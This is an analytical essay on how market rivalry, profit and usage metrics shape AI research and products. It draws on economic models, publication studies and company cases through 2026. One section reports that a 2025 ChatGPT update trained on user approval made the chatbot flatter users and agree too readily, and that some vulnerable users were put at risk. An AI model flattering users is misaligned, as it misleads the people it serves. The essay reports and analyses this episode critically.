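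Here N₁ and N₂ are the stocks of past inventions in each field, S₁ is the number of scientists in field 1, and η₁ (eta) is their productivity. The equation for field 2 is the same with the labels swapped. The parameter δ (delta) measures path dependence, or how much past advances in a field make further advances there easier.

Suppose field 1 has 100 inventions, field 2 has 400, and η is 1 in both. If δ is 0, knowledge from each field is equally useful in the other, and a scientist produces 200 new ideas in either. If δ is 0.5, a scientist produces 141 in field 1 and 283 in field 2. The field that is already ahead therefore attracts scientists even when each of its inventions earns somewhat less.

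Prices push the other way. As a field advances, its products become more plentiful and cheaper, which reduces the profit on each new invention (π). Scientists stop moving when both fields reward them equally:

η₁ × N₁^δ × π₁ = η₂ × N₂^δ × π₂

This balance holds only if path dependence is weak enough that δσ is less than 1, where σ (sigma) measures how easily the inputs used in one field can replace those used in the other. If δσ is greater than 1, all research ends up in one field, and an early lead can determine which one.

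Acemoglu then works out where a government would place the scientists if it wanted to maximise welfare but could not change prices. His result is easiest to read using m, the profit on a sale as a fraction of its price:

(best N₂/N₁) ÷ (market's N₂/N₁) = [(m₁/m₂) × (1 − τ₂)/(1 − τ₁)]^(σ/(1 − δσ))

The symbol τ (tau) stands for the harm an advance does to outsiders, as a fraction of what it adds to output. If the formula gives 1, the market's mix is the best one, and a number below 1 means the mix has too much of technology 2.

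For example, suppose neither technology harms outsiders, but profit is a sixth of the price in field 1 and a third in field 2. The bracket then equals 0.5. With σ at 1.5 and no path dependence, the best ratio of technology 2 to technology 1 is 35% of the market's ratio. The two ratios differ because a scientist earns only the profit on each sale, while society gains from the whole product. With δ at 0.3, the best ratio falls to 15% of the market's, because the scientists drawn to field 2 by its higher profit share also make later inventions there easier.

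Acemoglu lists five reasons why the market may choose the wrong mix:

1. Some technologies have externalities, such as carbon emissions.
2. Markups differ between fields.
3. Researchers may prefer a topic because it is exciting or good for their reputations.
4. Technologies affect inequality, which society may care about but prices do not reflect.
5. Researchers may fail to coordinate, so that they explore too few approaches or stay too long with an inferior one.

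His formula covers only externalities and markups, because economists can try to measure those without guessing which technology will succeed. He mentions market share in a footnote, where he counts "defensive innovations" as a negative externality. These are inventions that established companies make to stop rivals from gaining share.

### From profit to dominance

The scientists in Acemoglu's model want profit, not dominance, and do not care how anyone else is doing. Using his result to criticize companies that pursue market share is therefore an inference.

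If investors paid 10% extra for inventions that could make a company dominant, and only field 2 offered such inventions, the premium would work like a 10% increase in profit there. With Acemoglu's estimates of σ and δ for automation, it would raise the market's ratio of technology 2 to technology 1 by about 30%. With his estimates for health care, the increase would be about 12%.

Whether that does harm depends on which technologies are easiest to dominate. If a neglected vaccine offered a secure monopoly, the premium would attract scientists the field needed. Critics therefore have to show either that dominance is easier to achieve in fields that already get too much research, or that the inventions that secure it are defensive.

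There is good evidence that research responds to rewards in general. Acemoglu cites Amy Finkelstein's study of US policies that enlarged the market for certain vaccines. Clinical trials of such vaccines became about 2.5 times as likely after the policies took effect. When the American Civil War cut off Britain's usual supply of cotton, British inventors produced many machines for spinning other varieties. There is much less evidence on markups. Acemoglu knew of only one relevant study, by Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams, which found that the US patent system favours research on late-stage cancer over early treatment and prevention. Patents run for a fixed term, so a drug that needs shorter trials has more years of protected sales.

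### Estimates for automation, health care and energy

Acemoglu applied his formula to three industries. The table gives his main estimates, based on changes over five-year periods.

| | Automation | Health care | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology the market favours | Automation | Cures | Fossil fuels |
| Alternative | Other technologies | Prevention | Clean technologies |
| Assumed cause | Harm to workers (τ = 0.07) | Markups of 170% on cures and 46% on prevention | Climate damage in the US (τ = 0.13) |
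| Best ratio as a share of the market's | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Welfare loss | 1% of consumption | 6% of health care consumption | 3% of consumption |

For automation, Acemoglu assumes that workers who lose their jobs suffer a 15% fall in wages, a cost that an employer buying a robot does not bear. If only half of workers would lose that much, the best ratio is 0.91 times the market's and the welfare loss is 0.2%.

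The energy estimate depends even more on which countries' climate damage he counts. He values the damage from a metric ton of carbon dioxide at $26 for the United States alone and $185 for the whole world. At the $185 value, the best policy is to end nearly all research on fossil-fuel technologies.

Health care is the only one of the three in which he measures markups, so it is the most relevant to market power. But he had no detailed data that sorted medical research into prevention and cure, so he used articles on 279 diseases to estimate how strongly research responds to need. He took the markups from the accounts of listed companies. He also ignored markups in a second estimate and compared how much healthy life each kind of treatment provides per dollar. The best ratio then rises to 0.58, a smaller distortion, but the estimated welfare loss triples to about 18%.

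High markups on cures are also weak evidence about dominance as a goal, because a drug company with no interest in its rank among competitors would still invest in treatments that sell at high prices. Acemoglu attributes the markups partly to light regulation and to how employers' insurance and Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, pay for treatment. He describes all these results as suggestive and concedes that a government trying to correct the direction of research might do worse than the market.

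### Crowding into the most lucrative problems

Rivalry can misdirect research even when no company has market power and every inventor receives exactly what their invention is worth to society. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) shows this using an example with two researchers and two unsolved problems.

Suppose solving one problem is worth $100 million and solving the other is worth $70 million. Each researcher has a 40% chance of solving whichever problem they choose. If both choose the same problem, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them solves it, and each is equally likely to get the reward. The table shows their expected earnings in millions of dollars.

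| Choice | Researcher A | Researcher B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work on the $100m problem | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| A works on the $100m problem, B on the $70m problem | 40 | 28 | 68 |

Both choose the $100 million problem. If B moved to the other one, B would lose $4 million and A would gain $8 million, but B has no reason to consider A's gain. Hopenhayn and Squintani prove that the same crowding occurs with many researchers and many problems, under standard assumptions about how discoveries arrive. The crowded problems are not necessarily important, since easy problems with modest rewards also attract people.

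The crowding can get worse over time. A valuable problem that nobody solves this year will still be valuable next year, so society can leave some for later, but competing researchers don't wait because somebody else would solve them first. Each success also forces everyone else working on that problem to move to a new one, which takes time and money.

Without such moves, the best allocation in Hopenhayn and Squintani's example is worth up to about 20% more than the market's. When they let new problems keep arriving and base the problems' values on patent data, the market achieves only 17% to 28% of the best possible result. This much larger loss is a poor guide to misdirected research, because the market solves the same mix of problems at the same rate as an ideal planner would. The entire loss comes from the cost of moving researchers around.

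A single company that employed both researchers in the example would put them on different problems and collect $68 million instead of $64 million, so the result doesn't help critics of monopoly. Hopenhayn and Squintani say the crowding happens because nobody owns an unsolved problem. They also cite later work by José Luis Moraga-González and colleagues, in which a merger reduces the crowding but does not make companies choose the projects that benefit society most.

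The result does support a narrower criticism, that races draw several companies toward one prize while other useful work goes undone. But Hopenhayn and Squintani's model leaves out a benefit of duplication, because it treats a second solution as worthless. If two companies build similar AI models, customers can choose between them and usually pay less.

### Has AI research narrowed?

Companies have become the main builders of advanced AI. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts their share of notable AI models at 90% by 2024. If rewards steer research, companies' growing role should have changed what the field studies.

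*A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found that the variety of topics in AI papers had stopped growing. Papers involving companies covered fewer topics than those from universities, but other researchers cited them more. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, and did less work on other methods, ethics, and uses in areas such as health.

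Newer studies find further concentration. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measured how much randomly paired papers differed in vocabulary, before and after 2022. Physics and mathematics stayed as varied, while computer science appeared to be converging on deep learning and generative AI. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracked topics at five conferences from 2017 to 2025. At one of them, papers on large language models rose sharply after 2022, to about 445 in 2025, while older topics such as machine translation levelled off. New specialities also appeared within the dominant topic, including models that look up documents before they answer and models that handle images as well as text. Whether the field has narrowed therefore depends partly on whether one counts language models as a single topic.

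These studies do not establish that companies caused the concentration. Language models began to do many tasks that had each needed a separate system, which gave every researcher a good reason to switch to them. A university scientist who wants citations has a similar incentive to a company that wants customers, and the crowding that Hopenhayn and Squintani describe can happen without companies. Company funding may still add to the effect. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers with such funding were also more insular and relied more on recent work. But large companies may choose to fund people who already work on popular topics.

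A narrower field is a problem only if the neglected approaches were worth pursuing. Acemoglu left fashion in research and lack of variety out of his estimates because nobody can observe what those approaches would have produced.

### Safety and other public goods

Safety research is partly a public good, meaning everyone benefits whether or not they paid for it. The theory predicts that companies will do too little of it, except where safer models also sell better.

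Published research only partly supports that prediction. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, comparing five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six leading US universities. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. One of the researchers is Tim O'Reilly, the critic who compared AI companies to Uber, so the team had no obvious reason to favor the companies.

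The groups differ more on individual topics than in total. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words linked to particular risks, and divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. The percentages below are each topic's share of a group's generative AI papers.

| Topic | Companies (1,527 papers) | Universities (3,578 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| False statements and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
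| Flattery, persuasion and similar behaviour | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |

As Acemoglu's theory would predict, companies publish relatively more about errors, which annoy their customers, and less about misinformation, which mostly harms others. The other rows fit the theory less well. Universities may publish more on medicine because they have medical schools, and neither group has paid much attention to models that flatter or persuade their users. A count of papers also can't show how much a company spends on safety, because companies don't always publish what they learn. Strauss and colleagues point to reports that Google DeepMind was holding back research for competitive reasons.

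Much of the companies' safety work concerns alignment, which means training models to do what people intend. Alignment research helped turn language models into usable products, so a company may fund it for commercial reasons and still make its models safer. A company has less reason to publish research that might reduce sales or help someone sue it.

Research on social media offers a comparison from an older industry. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that 49% of prominent studies had ties to industry. These ties were especially common in studies of how users share misinformation and rare in studies of how the platforms operate, where researchers would be most likely to find harm caused by the companies. Part of the difference may exist because some independent researchers choose to study platforms and avoid taking the companies' money.

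Safety research has grown quickly across the AI field. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). This growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that commercial rivalry deprives all safety research of resources, though the count does not separate company papers from university papers.

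The growth was uneven. About 72% of the safety papers concerned alignment training, attacks that test a model's defences, or interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. Only 28 of 2,182 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about deception by models, ways to control uncooperative models, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Silva's main concern is instead that safety research leaves out racial harm. Just 11% of safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics, and none named Black communities.

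These gaps may have causes other than profit. Silva's narrow definition puts most work on bias under ethics, and much research on dangerous capabilities appears in reports by companies and government institutes instead of at conferences. Conference reviewers may also prefer problems that can be scored numerically, since 94% of the safety papers used automated measurements. Such a preference would be one of the reputational incentives Acemoglu lists, which affect university researchers as well as companies.

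### Automation and tools that complement workers

An AI system can replace a worker or help the worker do more. A program that answers customers' complaints without staff automates the work, while one that finds the relevant records for a human agent complements the worker. Employers may profit from both, but only automation eliminates the worker's job, and the worker bears that loss.

Acemoglu has argued in earlier work that the AI field favours automation too much. He blames the influence of dominant companies and a research tradition dating from the 1950s that measures progress by whether a machine can match a human. A scientist who accepts that measure will see more prestige in replacing radiologists than in building better tools for them. Acemoglu treats this as a possible distortion and does not estimate its size.

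His figure of 0.82 for automation suggests that markets can favour automation, but it does not show that AI companies do. It combines the effect of industrial robots on US employment with patents from 66 countries between 1986 and 2015, before today's language models existed.

More recent evidence is indirect. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) covers more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences and finds growing interest in agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Agents are well suited to automation, but programmers can also use them to take on larger projects. Research on agents can therefore raise some workers' wages and eliminate other jobs, and a count of papers does not show which effect is larger.

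### Frey's case for decentralised research

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist and historian at Oxford, thinks the greatest risk is too little exploration. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise* (2025), he argues that central control works well when a country is catching up with known technology, but badly when nobody knows what will work next.

Frey's starkest example is the Soviet Union. It had excellent scientists and built a copy of Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, near Moscow, but officials in the capital directed the research. In California, engineers moved between startups that were trying many things at once. Frey draws on Friedrich Hayek's argument that planners fail because they cannot gather the local knowledge scattered among many people, however well they process data.

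Japan shows the same problem in a market economy. Close coordination between manufacturers and suppliers made its car workers 17% more productive than American ones by 1980, and about two-thirds of Japanese research went into improving production processes. That approach suited cars and electronics, but when software became more important, the established groups crowded out newcomers. In the US, by contrast, competition policy had made IBM sell its software separately from its hardware and had broken up AT&T.

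Frey's history is more convincing about countries than about companies. Soviet planners faced no rivals at home, whereas even a very large AI company loses customers if its research goes wrong. His cases also differ in many other ways, such as access to capital and foreign markets. The AT&T case is the best supported, because patenting rose after the breakup.

Frey's evidence on AI was already out of date when his article appeared. He wrote that language models scored only about 5% on ARC, a test of reasoning with visual puzzles, while leaner methods had passed 20%. OpenAI's o3 had scored more than 75% nine months earlier, in December 2024. That model combined a very large language model with training that taught it to reason at length, so it supports his view that progress needs new ideas as well as scale. But it came from one of the large companies he expected to hold progress back. He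 still says, in the World Economic Forum's *An Oxford professor on AI’s potential for humanity* (2026), that AI's "era of scaling" is ending.

Hopenhayn and Squintani's result challenges Frey's assumption that many independent researchers will try many different things. In their model, independent researchers crowd into the same few problems. After 2022, researchers rushed into language models at conferences open to people from any institution. Exploration may therefore require funders who deliberately support unfashionable work, as well as many competitors.

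Defenders of the large developers can reply that the direction of these companies' research matters less when they build a general-purpose model, because millions of people can explore uses for it. A hospital, a law firm and a school can all use the same language model for purposes its developers never chose. If the model is open-weight, they can also adapt it without asking permission.

Acemoglu's equations help show how much of this reply is right. Suppose a new AI model doubles the productivity of scientists working on prevention and of those working on cures. Then η₁ and η₂ both double, and each field advances twice as fast with the same number of scientists. Even the neglected field benefits greatly. But the market's mix of research depends on the ratio of η₂ to η₁, which has not changed. Scientists still go where the profits are, so research remains tilted toward cures.

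Developers also decide what a general-purpose model does well. If programmers pay more than nurses, a company has reason to improve its model at programming first, and nurses get whatever improvement carries over to their work. Some research requires more than a capable model. To learn how a chatbot affects its users, for example, researchers need records of real conversations. Strauss and colleagues point out that the companies hold those records and have legal and commercial reasons to keep them private.

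## What AI developers count as success

AI developers keep many records private, but they publish plenty of figures about their own success. When OpenAI (2026) announced a $122 billion funding round in March 2026, it listed more than 900 million weekly users, over 50 million subscribers and $2 billion of revenue a month. Many of its other figures were comparisons. It said ChatGPT had six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app, and that OpenAI's revenue was growing four times faster than the revenue of Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta had at the same stage.

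OpenAI says people spent four times as long on ChatGPT as on the next largest AI app, and also four times as long as on all other AI apps combined. Both figures can be right only if the next largest app accounts for nearly all the time people spend on ChatGPT's competitors, which is hard to accept.

Google publishes similar figures. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that outside developers were running nearly 32 billion tokens (short pieces of text, usually a little less than a word each) a minute through Google's models in October 2026, 40% more than three months earlier. Google's Carbon model also led one index of AI performance. The Gemini app has a billion monthly users, whereas OpenAI reported a billion weekly users in September. Someone who opens an app once a month is counted in every monthly total but in only about one in four weekly totals,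 so the two companies' user bases are not as close in size as the figures suggest.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put more weight on revenue. In a December 2025 interview that Fortune (2026) later quoted, he said Anthropic's revenue would quite likely pass OpenAI's within a year. He also said he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data centre, because a data centre is a cost. His forecast was correct, even though OpenAI's revenue almost tripled over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Although the forecast was a prediction and not a target, Amodei described Anthropic's prospects by comparing it with a rival.

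### Missions and measures

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI (2026) repeated this mission in its public policy agenda in June and pledged to resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few". *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that Anthropic's legal purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Neither OpenAI's mission nor Anthropic's legal purpose mentions users, revenue or market rank.

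OpenAI presents its growth as serving its mission. In its March announcement, it argued that the fastest way to spread the benefits of AI is to give people access to it early, and described its growth as both "commercial scale" and "mission scale". If that is right, the number of users is a reasonable proxy for broad benefit, at least for a product that most people use for free. But a user count gives equal weight to someone who depends on a chatbot at work and someone who would barely miss it. It also counts people whom the chatbot harms as successes if they keep using it.

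The evidence of benefit in these documents is mostly examples. Friar (2026) mentions in *The Work Now Within Reach* that AI-assisted research helped specialists at Boston Children's Hospital make more than 40 diagnoses in previously unsolved rare disease cases. That is a valuable result, but OpenAI gives no total for such benefits, or for harms, to compare with its billion users.

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) of the company's ability to serve customers "as measured by revenue". This treats the value that OpenAI captures as a measure of the value it creates. By that measure, solving a free user's problem counts only if the user also sees an advertisement or later pays for a subscription.

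Anthropic's share prospectus contains a similar tension. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Mowshowitz reads the core of its business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. He concludes that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and thinks the prospectus understates both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. However, a prospectus is a poor guide to a company's private priorities, because its lawyers have to list anything that might hurt investors, and almost every company lists losing to competitors.

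### Computing power

Friar's January essay compared OpenAI's revenue with its computing capacity, which the industry measures by the electrical power data centres draw. The last column below shows revenue divided by capacity.

| Year | Capacity (gigawatts) | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | $2bn | $10bn |
| 2024 | 0.6 | $6bn | $10bn |
| 2025 | about 1.9 | over $20bn | about $10.5bn |

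Friar concludes that more computing power would have brought in customers faster. That is plausible for 2024, because OpenAI complained in December of that year that it could not find enough capacity to meet demand (Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025). But computing power and revenue would also have risen together if growing revenue had allowed OpenAI to rent more machines, and three years of data is too little to tell which explanation is right.

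The largest buyers are spending far more than OpenAI earns. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026) gives four companies' plans for capital spending, most of it on data centres and equipment:

| Company | Planned for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220bn |
| Alphabet | up to $205bn |
| Microsoft | about $170bn |
| Meta | up to $145bn |
| Total | up to about $740bn |

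The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025 and have signed contracts for many years ahead. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's commitments alone total $1.08 trillion and run past 2031. That is more than Anthropic has promised to spend.

A company might buy computing power to serve its own customers or to keep it from competitors. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and would earn the company $9 billion, but a rival that bought it instead would take $2 billion of the company's profit. Buying it loses $1 billion but avoids a $2 billion loss, so the purchase is worthwhile only because it keeps the rival out. The same motive, known as pre-emption, leads incumbents to buy startups. If the data centre would earn $12 billion, the company would buy it even without rivals. The rival goes short in both cases, so a shortage among competitors does not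 prove that anyone intended it. Idle machines, exclusive contracts or a refusal to rent to competitors would be better evidence of intent.

Most of the available evidence points to demand. Google Cloud's revenue rose by 103% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 and its operating income roughly tripled, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Anthropic paid well above its long-term rates for extra capacity in the same quarter, which suggests it intended to use it. Competitors also rent capacity to one another. OpenAI rents from Google Cloud, and Anthropic rents from xAI, the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX.

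Renting from a rival also carries risk, because it gives the rival some power over Anthropic. According to PitchBook (2026), either side can end the xAI contract with 90 days' notice, and an emergency move would cost Anthropic an estimated $3 billion to $5 billion.

Suppliers of computing also fund some of the demand for it. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of investment in February, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia. OpenAI buys computing from both companies, and it justified the deals by citing surging demand from users. If users eventually pay enough to cover the cost, this is ordinary financing, but otherwise the suppliers will have paid for part of their own sales.

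The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that the race for computing power favors those who already have it. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* contends that the field treats the scale of computing and data as a proxy for performance because a few companies control both. The report also claimed that no profitable uses of AI were in sight, which Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 contradicts. The argument about incentives doesn't depend on that claim, but it leaves out how much developers gain by using less computing power. Friar reports that one of OpenAI's models helped cut the cost of running its products by 20%, and that its first custom chip produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt as competing systems in tests. A company that spends this much on electricity and chips has good reason to look for savings, though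 mainly in how it runs large models.

Companies can exclude others without meaning to. Friar describes a market in which "access to compute defines who can scale" and developers have to reserve capacity years in advance. A small developer that needs a large cluster next year may find that others have already reserved the capacity. Long contracts also encourage suppliers to build more, so the shortage may ease, but not necessarily in time to help that developer.

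### What founders have written about power

OpenAI's founders worried about a rival's power before the company had a product to sell. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to arrive anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to build it first. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued it in 2024 for allegedly abandoning its charitable mission, and the case made this and many of the founders' other early emails public.

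In September 2017, OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a possible for-profit company. Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, objected that the proposed structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control" over AGI. He reminded Musk that OpenAI was meant to prevent an AI dictatorship, which Musk feared Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind might create. He also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. These emails were released in a lawsuit, where each side chooses documents that help its case, so they may not be typical of the founders' discussions. Still, while OpenAI was a non-profit with no commercial product, its founders were already judging their position against Google's and arguing about who would be in charge.

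Altman returned to the subject in April 2026 in OpenAI's *Our principles*, which describes two possible futures. In one, a few companies control superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In the other, power is spread among many people. He prefers the second, and proposes to reach it by giving as many people as possible access to very capable AI. The Decoder notes that he leaves out a further possibility, a range of competing providers. The omission matters because people can have access to a powerful system without any say over its price, its rules or whether it stays available.

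Amodei has been more openly uneasy. In a podcast interview reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026), he called himself "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was concentrating in the industry, "almost overnight, almost by accident". He saw some randomness in which few people ended up leading such fast-growing companies. Chance may well explain that, but it explains much less about how the companies became so large, since each raised billions of dollars in order to grow, and Amodei himself had forecast two months earlier that his would overtake the leader.

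Amodei and his six co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. This would reduce their fortunes but not their control of Anthropic, which doesn't depend on their share of its profits. Amodei also argues that warning about risks is not in Anthropic's commercial interest. That is probably true for customers who worry about safety or lawsuits, although customers who hear that a model is dangerously capable also learn that it is capable.

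### The "code red" of December 2025

In late 2022 Google declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, which it feared might threaten its search business. Three years later, OpenAI used the same phrase about Google, as Goldman (2025) recounts. Google's Gemini 3 model, released in November 2025, had beaten OpenAI's on standard benchmarks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that on 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff to concentrate on ChatGPT and delay other work.

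In the "code red" memo, OpenAI's CEO asked for ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable, better personalised and able to handle a wider range of questions. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* describes daily calls and temporary transfers of staff. According to PPC Land, OpenAI delayed projects including advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse.

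OpenAI delayed advertising only briefly. In January 2026 Friar listed an ad-supported free tier as part of the business, and by the end of March an advertising trial had reached annualised revenue of more than $100 million. The effect on users is harder to judge. In May the newsletter Media, Ads + Commerce (2026) was pessimistic in *OpenAI's 'Code Red' Hasn't Revived ChatGPT's Flatlining Growth*. ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users in March, and OpenAI's products together had more than a billion in September, but by then the company had released several new models, any of which could have attracted users.

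This case supports the defenders of competition at least as well as the critics. A rival's rank prompted the decision, but OpenAI responded by trying to make its product faster and more reliable, and it postponed income to do so. This is the escape-competition effect in the model by Aghion and colleagues, in which a close rival gives a company more reason to improve. The decision hurt those who would have benefited from the delayed work, such as potential users of the health agent. As critics of rivalry would expect, OpenAI moved staff from newer uses of AI to the product on which it was competing with Google. But a company that cared only about long-term profit would probably have done the same, because ChatGPT brought in most of OpenAI's revenue.

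### How approval and usage shaped ChatGPT

OpenAI's problems with flattery are a better test, because the measure rewarded something that harmed some users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made the chatbot flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update within days and published its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

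According to that account, OpenAI had added a new training signal based on whether users gave the model's answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down. People sometimes prefer to hear that they are right, so the signal rewarded agreement. It also weakened an existing signal that had limited flattery. Before the release, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, and it gave the automated tests and user data more weight than the expert testers' concerns.

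*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in Khaleej Times, reports that changes to ChatGPT in 2025 raised usage but put some users at risk, and connects such decisions to OpenAI's need for growth. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and looks at whether people return, since returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. This is often true, because people abandon tools that do not help them. But a lonely person may return to a flattering chatbot every day and be worse off for it, and would be counted the same way as a satisfied customer.

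After OpenAI made ChatGPT safer, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "code orange" in October 2025. He told employees that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which quotes the investigation, reports that the announcement linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

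The reporting does not establish that OpenAI weakened its protections to meet the target. OpenAI did plan to give users more control over how the chatbot behaves, which could help adults get what they want but could also let vulnerable people choose the flattery that had harmed others. But it also retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, despite protests from users who found its successor cold. Similar protests had made the company bring the model back the previous year. By 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at perhaps 100,000 people, so retiring it put very little of OpenAI's usage at risk.

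### When developers gave something up

Developers have also limited products that they could have sold. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations, including Google and Microsoft, because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. It gave them access so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less certain practical gain in finding them.

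The restriction cost Anthropic some sales, but probably not many. In June, about two months later, it released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Nolan reports that its revenue still grew by about 144% in the second quarter. A developer that is short of computing power also gives up less by withholding a large model, because it could not have served everyone who wanted it. Meanwhile, Anthropic gained publicity and closer relations with some of the world's largest software companies. The decision may still have been a sincere attempt to protect the public, but because it also helped the company, it is a weak test of how much Anthropic would sacrifice.

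The Chinese developer Moonshot sacrificed a measurable amount of performance when it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement. Removing the material before release makes particular sense for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall the model or block requests once people have downloaded it.

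Moonshot's overall position does not seem to have suffered. By December the model led all open-weight models on an index discussed in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Most customers do not choose a model for its ability to attack computers, and some may prefer one that is worse at it. By publishing both scores, Moonshot also showed that it had the more capable version and had chosen not to release it. Even so, a company that cared only about rank would have had no reason to accept the lower score, though the resulting model was still very good at hacking.

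Anthropic's refusal to give the US military unrestricted access to its models was riskier. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for foreign adversaries. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports the company's warning that this could jeopardise billions of dollars in revenue. That figure may be high, because Anthropic was fighting the designation in court and had a reason to emphasise the damage. The refusal may have appealed to some customers and employees, but Anthropic could not have counted on their support to make up for losing the government's business. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of a developer accepting a large commercial risk.

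### Whether the measure caused the decisions

A company often has several reasons for the same decision. OpenAI's "code red" and most of the spending on computing power would make sense even for a company that cared about profit but not about rank. Losing customers to Google would have reduced OpenAI's profits, and a company with more demand than it can serve will buy more computing power whether or not it wants to beat anyone.

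The sycophantic update is the strongest evidence that a measure changed a product. OpenAI itself explained how this happened, and a warning from its testers had conflicted with the measure. But the measure was users' approval of individual answers, and a small company with no hope of leading the market could have made the same mistake. The "code orange" is closer to what the critics claim, because it combined competitive pressure with a usage target. However, there is no documented change to the chatbot that managers made to reach the target and would otherwise have rejected.

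The cases of restraint show that competition leaves developers some freedom. Anthropic and Moonshot could accept a delay or a lower score and remain near the top of their markets. They might have decided differently if the choice had threatened to put them out of business, and nobody has yet observed a leading developer in that position. The public also hears about a biased selection of decisions. Journalists find out about decisions that go badly, and companies announce those that make them look responsible, but ordinary decisions about what to train, test or postpone rarely become public.

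In their emails, OpenAI's founders said they wanted to get ahead of Google and gave the danger of Google's power as a reason. They had no revenue, users or shareholders at the time, which further complicates the critics' argument. Investors and usage targets may have strengthened the rivalry, but they did not start it. A developer that stopped counting users and revenue might still race if its leaders believed somebody worse would otherwise win.

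## Whether a lead in AI lasts

A developer that races because it fears a worse developer would win is assuming that the winner would stay ahead. If rivals can match any new model within months, winning matters much less, and the critics' claim that AI will concentrate power is much weaker.

The record since 2023 partly supports each side. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were the leading developers in mid-2023 and still are in December 2026, but their order has changed. OpenAI was the clear leader then, and Anthropic now has about 1.7 times OpenAI's revenue.

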